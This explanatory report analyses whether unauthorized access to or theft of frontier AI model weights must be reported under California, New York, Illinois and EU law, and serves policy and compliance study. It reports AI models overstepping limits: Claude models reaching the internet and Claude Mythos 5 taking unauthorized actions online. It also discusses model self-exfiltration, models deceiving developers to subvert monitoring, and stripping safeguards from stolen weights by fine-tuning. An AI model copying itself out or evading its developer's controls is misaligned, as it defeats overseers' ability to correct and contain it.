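# Unauthorized access to AI model weights as a legally reportable incident

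## Model weights and the laws that require incident reports

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a complete copy can run the model and change it, so the companies building the most capable models mostly keep their weights secret. Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require, or will soon require, these companies to report certain dangerous events to a government body. The three state laws require a report of stolen weights only when the theft results in death or bodily injury, while the EU's Code of Practice lists the removal of weights from a developer's systems as a serious cybersecurity breach in itself.

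### What a copy of the weights gives its holder

A neural network turns an input into an output through a huge amount of simple arithmetic, performed in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. A weight of 0.9 keeps a signal at nearly full strength, while a weight of 0.01 almost removes it. The weights start out random. During training, the developer's software feeds the model vast numbers of examples, measures the error in each output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, Nee's explainer for privacy professionals, describes the finished weights as all the patterns, rules and facts that the AI "has successfully memorized". The legal definition is close to the technical one. AGORA's *California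 Senate Bill 53* (2025), an archived copy of the California statute, defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs.

Copying a model's weights costs very little compared with the enormous expense of producing them. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes. That fits on an ordinary external hard drive, and a connection running at one gigabit per second could transfer it in about four and a half hours. The thief would not need the training data or the months of computing that went into the original.

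Anyone who obtains the weights still needs software that arranges them in the right structure, and hardware to run it on. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which deals with models whose developers publish the weights deliberately, says that serving and fine-tuning the largest models still takes expertise and money, so the misuse risk lies mainly with well-resourced actors. These requirements offer limited protection after a theft, because an intruder able to break into a frontier laboratory is quite likely to be well resourced already, and could also post the file online for others.

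Most of what researchers know about how safeguards hold up outside a developer's control comes from these open-weight models, since anyone can download and study them. The findings should also apply to stolen weights, because whoever holds the file can do the same things with it either way. Developers place some safeguards in the model and others around it. Those around it include filters that screen prompts and answers, monitoring for abuse, and the power to close an account. These run on the developer's own servers, so they don't protect a copy of the weights that someone runs elsewhere.

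Other safeguards are behaviors learned in training and stored in the weights, such as refusing to help with a weapon. The copy keeps these safeguards, but its holder can remove them by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of new examples. Researchers have developed techniques to make weights resist this kind of tampering. According to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse these techniques. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) states that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so anti-tampering methods can at best make removing them onerous. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

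A more promising defence is to filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* update cites evidence that this holds up better, though a determined person who has the weights can still try to add the missing knowledge.

The developer also loses any way to correct a mistake. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users, and within days the company restored the older version for everyone. It could do so because the only copies were on servers it controlled. Once someone else has a copy, the developer cannot see who is running it or for what purpose, fix it, or recall it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that fine-tuning or direct editing can remove even labels built into the weights to mark output as machine-made.

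How much a theft matters depends partly on which models can already be downloaded for free. The EU's Code of Practice, whose relevant part is online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, exempts a model from its security commitment if at least one model with downloadable weights is more capable. This is sensible because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one available for free. In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report 2025* update put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, with the gap shrinking. A stolen copy therefore probably loses value fairly quickly, and the theft of the newest models, including unreleased ones, would matter most.

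### Securing weights, reporting incidents and telling the public

An incident reporting duty is a legal obligation to tell a named authority, within a set time, that a defined kind of event has occurred. It differs from the duty to keep weights secure, though people often confuse the two. California's statute contains both, in separate sections.

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how they manage catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The statute sets no minimum level of protection, so each developer writes its own standard. The EU's Code requires more of its signatories, who must name the kinds of attackers they intend to withstand, including insiders and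 outside groups not backed by a state, and implement the protective measures listed in an appendix or equivalents that achieve the same objectives.

The reporting duty applies when those precautions fail. Going by the legislative findings in the AGORA copy of SB 53, its purpose is to let the government monitor and respond to emerging risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) argues that, in the longer term, incident reports can also build up the evidence needed for forecasting and emergency planning. In February 2026, the same report judged it too early to assess what the EU's Code had achieved for society's resilience.

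When criminals steal customer records, breach notification laws typically require the company to tell the customers, who can then change a password or watch a bank account. A theft of weights has no such obvious group to notify. The frontier AI laws instead require companies to report to officials, and all three states exempt the reports from their public-records laws. California's public eventually gets an annual summary of anonymized, aggregated incidents from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), which receives the state's reports.

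A laboratory that ignores its own published security practices breaks the security rule even if nobody breaks in and it has no theft to report. Another laboratory might follow its framework exactly and still lose its weights to a skilled intruder. It would then have to report the event if the event met the legal definition, but the public might not hear about it for months, or ever.

### The four regimes

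California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above 500 million dollars in the preceding calendar year. Only large frontier developers must publish a framework, but every frontier developer must report incidents, even if it has no revenue. The state encourages reports about smaller models but does not require them.

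Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and a thorough rewrite on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The first version covered models that both met the 10^26 threshold and had computing costs above 100 million dollars, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the old article and adopts California's two thresholds. Commentary from the winter before the rewrite therefore often describes provisions that no longer exist. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and excludes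 academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities.

These definitions apply to whoever trained the model. Companies that only use, license or host somebody else's model are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A cloud company may well hold a copy of a developer's weights. If an intruder took that copy from the cloud company's machines, any duty to report under the Act would fall on the developer, who would first have to learn of the theft.

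Illinois came third, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the act as using the same core template as the other two laws, with compulsory outside audits added. It has the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and 500 million dollars.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, but it does not require the framework, which covers weight security, until 1 January 2028. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) gives the same date for the framework, while Nee writes that the law requires safeguards for model weights from 1 January 2027. The incident reporting section has no later start date, so throughout 2027 Illinois will require reports of critical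 safety incidents without yet requiring a security framework.

New York and Illinois require every frontier developer to report incidents, but only large frontier developers face civil fines for failing to do so. The fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

The European regime combines a binding law with a voluntary document. The AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Its strictest duties, including incident reporting, apply to providers of models "with systemic risk", roughly those at or near the frontier of capability. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a tenth of the American figure, but the provider can contest the presumption. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would be presumed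 to have systemic risk under the Act but would not be covered by any of the three state laws.

The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years and urged the European Commission to raise it or find other ways to narrow its scope.

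The Code of Practice, which dates from 10 July 2025, is voluntary. A provider that signs it can show compliance with the Act by following it. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI as signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta was not on the list as of April 2026. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and demonstrate their compliance some other way.

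The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models released before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission has had the power to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, so its AI Office, which supervises these models and receives the incident reports, now has its full powers. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that entered into force a few days before enforcement began, postponed several other parts of the Act but not the general-purpose duties, according to the National Law Review.

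The United States has no comprehensive federal duty of this kind as of December 2026. Executive Order 14110 created a partial one in 2023. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the order set reporting requirements for models above the same 10^26 threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Daily Herald reported that Pritzker complained at the Illinois signing that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation. General cyber rules may still apply to some thefts.

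Federal policy may even weaken the state laws. A later Trump order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", and Davis Wright Tremaine considers the New York and California laws possible prime targets. Under current law, a developer whose weights were stolen in early December 2026 would have to consider two of the four regimes, California's and the EU's.

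| Regime | Status in early December 2026 | Developers covered by the reporting duty |
|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations; framework duty only above $500 million in revenue |
| New York: RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Same thresholds; model must have a link to New York; academic research exempt |
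| Illinois: Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties start 1 January 2028 | Same thresholds |
| EU: AI Act, with the voluntary Code of Practice | Duties apply since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026; older models have until 2 August 2027 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk on the EU market, presumed above 10^25 operations; the Code applies to signatories |

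## What counts as unauthorized access to weights

California, New York and Illinois all describe an incident involving weights as "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" the weights of a frontier model. Each law also requires the act to result in death or bodily injury, which probably rules out most thefts. But an injury only counts if it results from one of these three acts, and the statutes don't define the acts or the word "unauthorized."

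AGORA's copy of SB 53 defines a model weight as a number that training adjusts and that helps turn inputs into outputs. The first condition excludes the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, because engineers usually set it themselves. The second excludes the running averages of recent adjustments that training software keeps. These averages change during training and can take up more space than the weights, but they play no part in producing the model's answers, so a thief who took only the averages would have no weights.

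The glossary of the EU's Code of Practice, in the Future of Life Institute copy, defines "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" as "access or transfer of weights or associated assets" from secure storage by the model itself or by an unauthorized actor. An intruder who reads the weights without transferring them has therefore exfiltrated them in the Code's sense, though not in the ordinary one. The glossary does not define "associated assets".

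### Evidence of access, modification and exfiltration

Access is the broadest of the three acts. Someone who opens and reads a weight file has accessed the weights, even without changing or taking anything. Even a serious break-in to a developer's email and payroll systems is not access to the weights if the intruder never reaches the machines that hold them.

The difficult case in between is an intruder who takes over an administrator's account that can read the weight store and keeps it for six days, with no copying shown in the logs. In everyday English a person can have access to a room without going in, so the intruder arguably had access the whole time. But "access" can also mean the act of getting in. California's computer-crime statute, section 502 of the Penal Code, uses this second sense, defining access through actions such as gaining entry to a system or causing output from it.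 Courts don't have to borrow that definition for SB 53, but it is workable. Under it, an intruder probably gained access by logging in to the weight store, but not by holding a working password without using it.

A developer can apply this line only if it has the right records. Storage software can log every time an account reads a file, but someone has to turn the logging on, and an intruder with administrator privileges may be able to delete entries. If the developer only monitored for large transfers and found none, the whole file probably didn't leave over the network, but someone could still have read it.

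A developer can detect modification by computing the weight file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one weight does, and comparing it with the original hash. The original must have been stored where the intruder couldn't alter it. Hashes are less useful during training, because the weights change constantly, so the developer has to check saved snapshots against the record of what the training software did. An intruder could also change the weights indirectly, by slipping harmful examples into the data that the developer's own software trains on. Signatories to the Code are asked to check training data for tampering. It is unclear whether such tampering would count as "modification of" the weights under the state laws, because the intruder altered only the data but caused the weights to change, presumably on purpose.

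Exfiltration can be hard to detect because copying the weights leaves the original in place. The Code's security appendix lists measures that would also produce evidence: a registry of every device and location that stores the weights, alerts when someone copies them to a device the company doesn't manage, and software that monitors networks for suspicious activity. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) reported that Anthropic had restricted outbound network traffic to help detect and prevent theft of weights. Such limits are more effective when the files are large. If a developer's systems let only 10 gigabytes leave per day, a two-terabyte model would take 200 days to exfiltrate. But carrying the weights out on a hard drive creates no outbound traffic, and the developer might first learn of the theft when the weights appear online.

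AI companies don't entirely agree that access alone should count. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve developers' policies, describes weight security as measures to prevent "model weight access by unauthorized actors". But a June policy proposal from Anthropic (2026) defines the reportable event as unauthorized exfiltration or malicious modification, not access alone. Under that wording, the intruder with the administrator's account would have caused no reportable incident unless a copy left the developer's systems. A developer may never be able to prove that no copy left, so whether it had to report would depend heavily on the quality of its logs.

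### Insiders, licensees and cloud hosts

Keeping the three acts separate helps when an employee with valid credentials copies the weights for a rival. The access was arguably authorized, because the company allowed the employee to open the file, but it had not allowed anyone to send the file to a competitor. Nothing in the state definition limits it to outsiders, and "unauthorized" most naturally applies to all three acts, so the copying is unauthorized exfiltration even if the access was authorized.

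In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a Georgia police sergeant did not violate the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when he ran a license plate through a police database in return for money, because he was entitled to look up plates in that database, whatever his reason. By the same logic, an employee with permission to open the weight store doesn't lose that permission by having a bad motive. The case is only an analogy, and it doesn't help an employee who then gives the weights to a rival, which nobody had permission to do.

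The EU wording is weaker on this point if read literally, because it applies only if the *actor* was unauthorized. An employee with read permission is arguably an authorized actor doing something unauthorized. I doubt a regulator would accept this defence.

 The Code's recitals call for interpretation in light of its purpose, and its glossary counts disgruntled employees and infiltrators as insider threats.

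Accidents are harder to classify. An earlier draft of the RAISE Act, still on the New York State Senate website, listed "inadvertent release" of weights alongside theft, but the amended act does not. If an engineer uploads the weights to a public site by mistake, the company never approved the transfer, yet "exfiltration" usually suggests an intent to take something. Strangers who then download the file would have a copy the developer never agreed to give them, which looks like unauthorized access under any interpretation.

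Developers also give weights to other companies, either to license the model or to run it in a cloud company's data center. The state definition doesn't require that the weights be taken from the developer's own machines, so it covers a leak by a licensee or a host. Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in a similar way in 2023, after Meta had shared it with approved researchers. However, most of the evidence will be in the other company's logs. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) notes that Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard calls for audits and documented compliance when its models run in third-party environments. The standard also lists which attackers Anthropic promises to defend against and which are out of scope, but a theft by an out-of-scope attacker is still unauthorized access.

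A licensee might also fine-tune the weights in a way the license forbids, without sharing them. Under a literal reading, this is unauthorized modification even though the developer's original is untouched, which seems too broad. Anthropic's proposal avoids this by covering only modification that is "unauthorized, deliberate, malicious", which would exclude most license disputes and accidental file corruption by an engineer.

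### Encrypted, partial and altered copies

A thief who takes an encrypted copy without the key has a file of apparently random numbers. The Code calls for encryption with at least 256-bit security, which means about 10^77 possible keys, far too many to try. One can argue that the thief has no weights, because the file can't turn any input into an output, or that the thief has taken the weights in a form that can't be read. California's breach notification law for personal data generally exempts encrypted data unless the thief also obtains the key, but the frontier AI laws contain no such rule.

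It is probably most practical to count copying encrypted weights as access only once the thief also has the key, but to record the copying as a possible exfiltration. A thief can keep the file for years and steal the key later, and the developer may then see only a small intrusion into its key storage, which nobody would connect to the earlier theft without a record of it.

Large models are also split into pieces, called shards, because one machine can't hold the whole file in memory. If a trillion-weight model is split into 100 equal shards, each shard has ten billion weights. Each of those weights meets the statutory definition of a model weight, but the incident definition refers to "the model weights" of a model, which could mean the full set, and a single shard won't run. On that reading, however, a thief who took one shard a week would commit no exfiltration until the hundredth week.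 That would be strange, so the better reading is that a substantial part is enough, though none of the laws gives a percentage.

A thief might instead shrink the model first. Rounding each weight from 16 bits to 4 cuts a two-terabyte file to about 500 gigabytes, and the model usually still works well. Almost every number in the smaller file differs from the original, but the file should still count as a copy.

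Under the state laws, a version that the developer fine-tunes from a frontier model is also a frontier model, because the computing threshold includes later fine-tuning. The Code's glossary defines "model" to cover different versions, including those with few or no safeguards. Developers sometimes make such versions for testing, and these would be particularly attractive to steal because the thief wouldn't have to remove the safeguards.

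### A model that copies itself out

A model that works as an agent can issue commands that other software carries out. If those commands could reach both the weight store and the internet, the model could in principle send its own weights to an outside server, which is called self-exfiltration. The Code covers self-exfiltration by name and treats AI models, like employees, as potential insider threats. The main precaution is to use sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can reach.

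The state definition doesn't mention who or what carries out the act. Self-exfiltration seems to fit, since nobody authorized the transfer. The laws also have separate categories for loss of control and for models that deceive their developers, so a lawyer could argue that the legislatures meant those categories to cover a model's own misbehavior. But nothing in the text prevents the categories from overlapping. The New York State Senate's earlier draft was clearer because it listed the "escape" of weights next to theft.

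A model that acts outside its permitted environment has not necessarily copied its own weights. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* describes Claude models reaching the internet because a third party's test environment was misconfigured. In a separate test, which the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4, Claude Mythos 5 had internet access by design and took unauthorized actions online. A model can do this by sending commands over the network while its weights stay on the server. To establish that a model copied its own weights out (self-exfiltration), investigators would need the same evidence as for a human thief, plus the record of the commands the model issued.

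### Stolen secrets, stolen accounts and distillation

A spy could steal the source code a laboratory uses for training, or its notes on which methods work best, without taking any weights. Such a theft can be very valuable because a rival with enough computing power could use the methods in all its future models, whereas a stolen set of weights goes out of date. But the state definition doesn't cover code or methods, because they are not numbers that training adjusts. The Code's "associated assets" might include some of this material, such as the software needed to run the model, but the phrase probably doesn't cover general research secrets.

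Using a hosted model with a customer's stolen password should not count as unauthorized access to its weights. The thief's prompts make the server read the weights, but the thief receives only the answers and can't run, inspect or alter the model. New York's drafting history supports this distinction between using a model and accessing its weights. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* shows that the version the legislature passed in June 2025 listed "unauthorized use of a frontier model" separately from theft of its weights. The amended act dropped the entry for unauthorized use. This reasoning does not cover a stolen password belonging to an engineer who can open the weight store.

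An imitator can also use stolen or fake accounts for distillation, which means sending the original model many prompts, saving the answers, and training a new model to respond in the same way. If the original answers prompt x with y, the training software adjusts the new model's weights, θ, to minimize the average of −log p(y | x; θ), where p is the probability the new model gives to y. A lower average means a closer imitation. The formula uses the original's answers but not its weights.

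The imitator's weights also differ from the original's. It may have a different structure and far fewer weights. Even two networks of the same design can behave identically with different weights, because swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change any output. A layer of only ten units has 3,628,800 possible orderings. Distillation copies some of what a model can do without taking its weights, though a developer may still have good reasons to call it theft.

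There is a small exception for services that return the probabilities behind an answer as well as the answer, because an attacker can use those probabilities to calculate some of the actual weights. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models in this way, up to a simple mathematical transformation. This is much closer to exfiltrating a shard than to distillation. The Code's security measures include limits on the rate of output, which slow this kind of extraction.

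Developers also distill their own best models into smaller, cheaper ones. The earlier RAISE draft treated these as frontier models, but the current New York State Senate text, like the California and Illinois laws, has no such provision. A distilled model with new weights is probably outside all three laws unless its own training passed 10^26 operations, so the theft of a capable small model might not be reportable.

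### Published weights and unfinished models

When a developer publishes weights for anyone to download, it authorizes the public to have them, so there is little left to steal. The state laws require security practices only for "unreleased model weights", and the Code's security commitment ends once the parameters are publicly available. "Unreleased" must mean "unpublished" here. If it meant that the model was not yet on sale, a developer could leave the weights of its commercial chatbots out of its framework, which would defeat the laws' purpose.

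The incident definition doesn't contain the word "unreleased", so it can still apply to published weights. An intruder could replace the file on the developer's download page with a version containing a hidden flaw, and everyone who downloaded it afterwards would get the altered model. This would be unauthorized modification, even though anyone was free to read the original. A company might also publish one version of a model and keep others private, and the private versions can still be stolen.

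Weights stolen during training may not yet belong to a frontier model. California and New York define a frontier developer to include someone who has started training and "intends to use" enough computing power, but they define a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Suppose a developer plans a run of 2 × 10^26 operations and a thief copies the weights when it is 40 percent complete. The developer is covered, but the model arguably isn't yet, because its training has used only 8 × 10^25 operations. At 60 percent, training would have used 1.2 × 10^26 operations and the model would clearly qualify.

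One can reasonably argue that the earlier snapshot is covered too. The definition of a developer refers to starting to train "a frontier model", which makes sense only if a model can be one before its training is finished. This argument is weaker in Illinois, where the General Assembly's text omits the words about intended computing power. Both California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold, so a cautious developer could report voluntarily. The Code avoids much of the difficulty because its security and reporting commitments apply across "the entire model lifecycle", including development before release, although the AI Act exempts some research.

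## American state laws and the requirement of death or injury

The three state laws require a developer to report the theft of its model weights only if the theft involves death or bodily injury, even when the developer can prove that an intruder copied the complete weights. California's legislature added this condition late in the drafting of SB 53, and New York and Illinois then adopted it.

All three laws call a reportable event a "critical safety incident" and define it by four categories. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, describe the three definitions as identical. This matches the statutes, since the same four categories, with the same words about injury, appear in the Illinois General Assembly's public act and in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the text of the March 2026 amendment.

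| Category | Event | Harm or risk required |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Unauthorized access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights | Death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophic harm | A "catastrophic risk" materializes | Harm resulting from it |
| Loss of control | The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception | A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior | No injury, but the behavior must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |

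A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commits a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user.

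None of the laws defines "bodily injury". Since the definition of catastrophic risk refers to "serious injury", "bodily injury" presumably includes minor injuries, and one victim is enough. A burglar who breaks a guard's wrist while carrying a drive containing the weights out of a data center might therefore cause a critical safety incident, although the developer could argue that the burglary, not the access to the weights, caused the injury. A foreign intelligence service that took the same weights over the network without injuring anyone would not cause one. Financial loss, however large, doesn't count in the weights category.

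The drafting history strongly suggests that the words "that results in death or bodily injury" apply to every item in the list they follow. Courts sometimes apply a closing phrase only to the last item. On that reading, a developer would have to report access alone even if nobody was hurt, but would have to report removal of the weights only if someone was hurt. That would be strange, because removal is the more serious act.

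### How the injury condition entered the laws

SB 53 was State Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at a frontier AI law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and convened a group of experts. SB 53 was meant to put their final report into practice. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes the bill as it stood on 8 July. In that draft, unauthorized access to a model's weights was a critical safety incident even if it caused no harm. Loss of control counted if it caused financial or property damage, even if no one was injured, and the deception category did not require an increase in catastrophic risk.

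By 5 September the bill had changed in all three respects. According to a second analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, published for a hearing on 11 September, amendments had narrowed some categories of incident to "those that actually result in harm". The analysis lists this among several changes that addressed "opposition concerns". Other changes on the list removed the independent audits, raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

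The analysis does not say who asked for the injury condition or why. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless amended. The committee noted that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions, because the amendments had gone into print only late the previous week. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

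The change had a probably unintended effect on another part of the bill. In July the committee had proposed that developers alert law enforcement within 24 hours if a critical incident presented an imminent threat. Under the July definition, this would have covered a theft discovered before anyone had used the weights. The enacted rule still applies only to a "critical safety incident" that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, but now a theft doesn't become such an incident until somebody has died or been injured. Read literally, the rule doesn't require a developer to warn anyone if it learns that thieves plan to use its model against a hospital the next day, unless the theft has already led to a death or injury.

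The enacted bill's chapter on whistleblowers has a second definition of a critical safety incident. In AGORA's copy, this definition covers the weights of any foundation model, even one below the computing threshold, and counts property damage or loss as well as death and injury. The chapter uses it to identify the employees it protects, who are those whose jobs involve the risk of such incidents. The definition creates no duty to report incidents. A court would probably infer that the legislature deliberately left property out of the reporting duty, but the omission could also be a drafting oversight, since the bill changed so much so late.

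New York started from a different definition. According to Hunton, the bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to report theft of weights or unauthorized access to them if the event provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". An earlier draft on the New York State Senate website defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a frontier model caused or materially enabled in certain ways. The list of reportable events closely followed the one in SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed in California, and nearly became the rule in New York.

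This condition concerned risk, so a theft could meet it before anyone used the weights. The theft of a leading model with dangerous capabilities would probably have qualified, because the thief could strip out its safeguards. The condition probably wouldn't have covered the theft of an old model less capable than those anyone can download for free. In cases between these, developers would have had to decide for themselves what counted as demonstrable evidence.

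Governor Hochul objected to the bill as a whole, writing in a memorandum quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". MultiState reports that she threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with California's, before negotiating a compromise with its sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), legislators secured a 72-hour reporting deadline, instead of the 15 days in California's law and Hochul's proposal, and a duty to report incidents that a developer reasonably believes have occurred. However, they did not keep their definition of an incident. New York developers will therefore have to report faster than California's, but about far fewer events than the legislature first intended.

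The first text was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law. Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, so by a literal count that day was 19 March 2026. She signed the replacement on 27 March. For about eight days, New York may therefore have had a law that required reports of some weight thefts even if no one was injured.

Illinois adopted the narrower definition unchanged. Governor Pritzker signed the act ten days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack that would test the definition in California.

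### Tracing a death back to a theft

In a hypothetical case, intruders copy a frontier model's weights in March, and the developer notices in April. In October a criminal gang uses a copy, with its safeguards removed, to break into a hospital's network and lock the patient records. A patient dies while staff are working without the records. The developer has a duty to report only if the theft "resulted in" this death.

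Courts often start by asking whether the death would have happened anyway. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court interpreted a drug law that imposes a longer sentence on a dealer if "death results" from the drug. A user had died with several drugs in his system, and medical experts could not say that he would have lived without the heroin Burrage had sold him. The Court held that it was not enough for the heroin to have contributed to the death. A court might accept a looser connection under SB 53, because *Burrage* was a criminal case, in which courts have reason to read a statute narrowly, whereas courts must interpret SB 53 "liberally" to achieve its purposes. Still, the drafters used "materially contribute" in the definition of catastrophic risk and "results in" in the provision on weights, which suggests that they wanted a closer link for weights.

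In the hospital case, the first problem is proving medically that the attack caused a death, since seriously ill patients sometimes die even when every computer works. In September 2020, a ransomware attack on the University Hospital in Düsseldorf led an ambulance to take a critically ill woman to another city, and she died. German prosecutors investigated whether the attackers were responsible for her death but concluded they could not prove that the delay had caused it. After a 2024 attack on a pathology company serving London hospitals, one hospital trust took about a year to confirm publicly that a long wait for a blood test had contributed to a patient's death. Even that finding might not satisfy the test in *Burrage*, because the delay was only one of several factors.

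The second problem is whether the gang needed the stolen model. If a free open-weight model could have broken into the same hospital, which is quite plausible if the hospital had poor security, the patient would probably have died even without the theft. The link is clearest when the attack required a capability that only the stolen model had, but a developer may struggle to show whether it did without knowing exactly how the gang used the model.

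A developer might also argue that the gang's crime broke the chain of causation. Under the earlier New York draft, harm by an intervening human counted as the result of a developer's activities only if those activities had made the harm substantially easier or more likely. The current New York law has no such rule, though it allows a large developer to argue that another person or factor was responsible for an alleged harm. That provision looks more useful for contesting blame than for avoiding a report. A court would probably not hold that a criminal's decision to misuse the weights always breaks the chain. Stolen weights cannot injure anyone until somebody runs them, so the weights category would then hardly ever apply to theft.

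In practice, no single organization would know all the relevant facts. The hospital would know about the death and the failed computers, and the developer would know about the theft, but possibly only the gang would know that it had used the stolen model. The developer can't monitor a copy on the gang's machines, and it normally isn't possible to tell from malicious code which model wrote it. The state AI laws don't require the hospital or the police to tell the developer what they find, and the police may prefer to keep an investigation secret.

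Some evidence could still connect the theft to the death. Police might seize the gang's server and find the weight file, which the developer could match to its own by hash if the copy were exact. Fine-tuning would change the hash, but most of the weights would probably still be very close to the originals. A gang member might also confess, or investigators might find messages about buying the model.

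Suppose developers detect 80 percent of thefts, investigators identify the stolen model in 20 percent of attacks, and doctors can attribute a death to the attack in 30 percent of cases. If these probabilities are independent, all three facts are established in 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.048, or about 5 percent, of the cases in which a stolen model causes a death. I made these numbers up as a rough illustration, and the 20 percent figure is probably too high.

 

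The category works better for modified weights than for stolen ones. Suppose an intruder alters the weights of a model that the developer is still running, and the altered model gives someone dangerous medical advice. The developer's own servers hold the prompt, the answer and the changed file, so the developer could plausibly connect all three within days. With stolen copies, the connection between the theft and the harm will usually emerge late, if at all, and by then the authorities will probably already know about the attack. Arnold and Llerena similarly criticize the laws in general, arguing that if developers report only massive damage or loss of life, officials learn little that they and the public don't already know.

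### Reports without an injury

The developer probably has no duty to report even a $5 billion attack with its stolen model, as long as people directed the attack and nobody was injured. Suppose the gang causes losses of that size by shutting down a payment network. The catastrophic harm category includes property losses above $1 billion, but the model must also have done one of the three listed things. It did not help with a weapon of mass destruction. The cyberattack doesn't count either, because the gang was directing it and the law requires that the model acted without meaningful human oversight. One could argue that a stolen model is "evading the control" of its developer, but that phrase describes something the model does, and in this case a human took it.

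All three laws define property as "tangible or intangible", which should include valuable trade secrets such as weights, so the stolen weights could themselves be the billion-dollar loss. An ordinary theft still would not qualify because, as in the payment attack, the model has not done anything. The argument is stronger if the model copies itself out on its own initiative. That might be theft if a human did it, and it fits the words about evading control fairly well.

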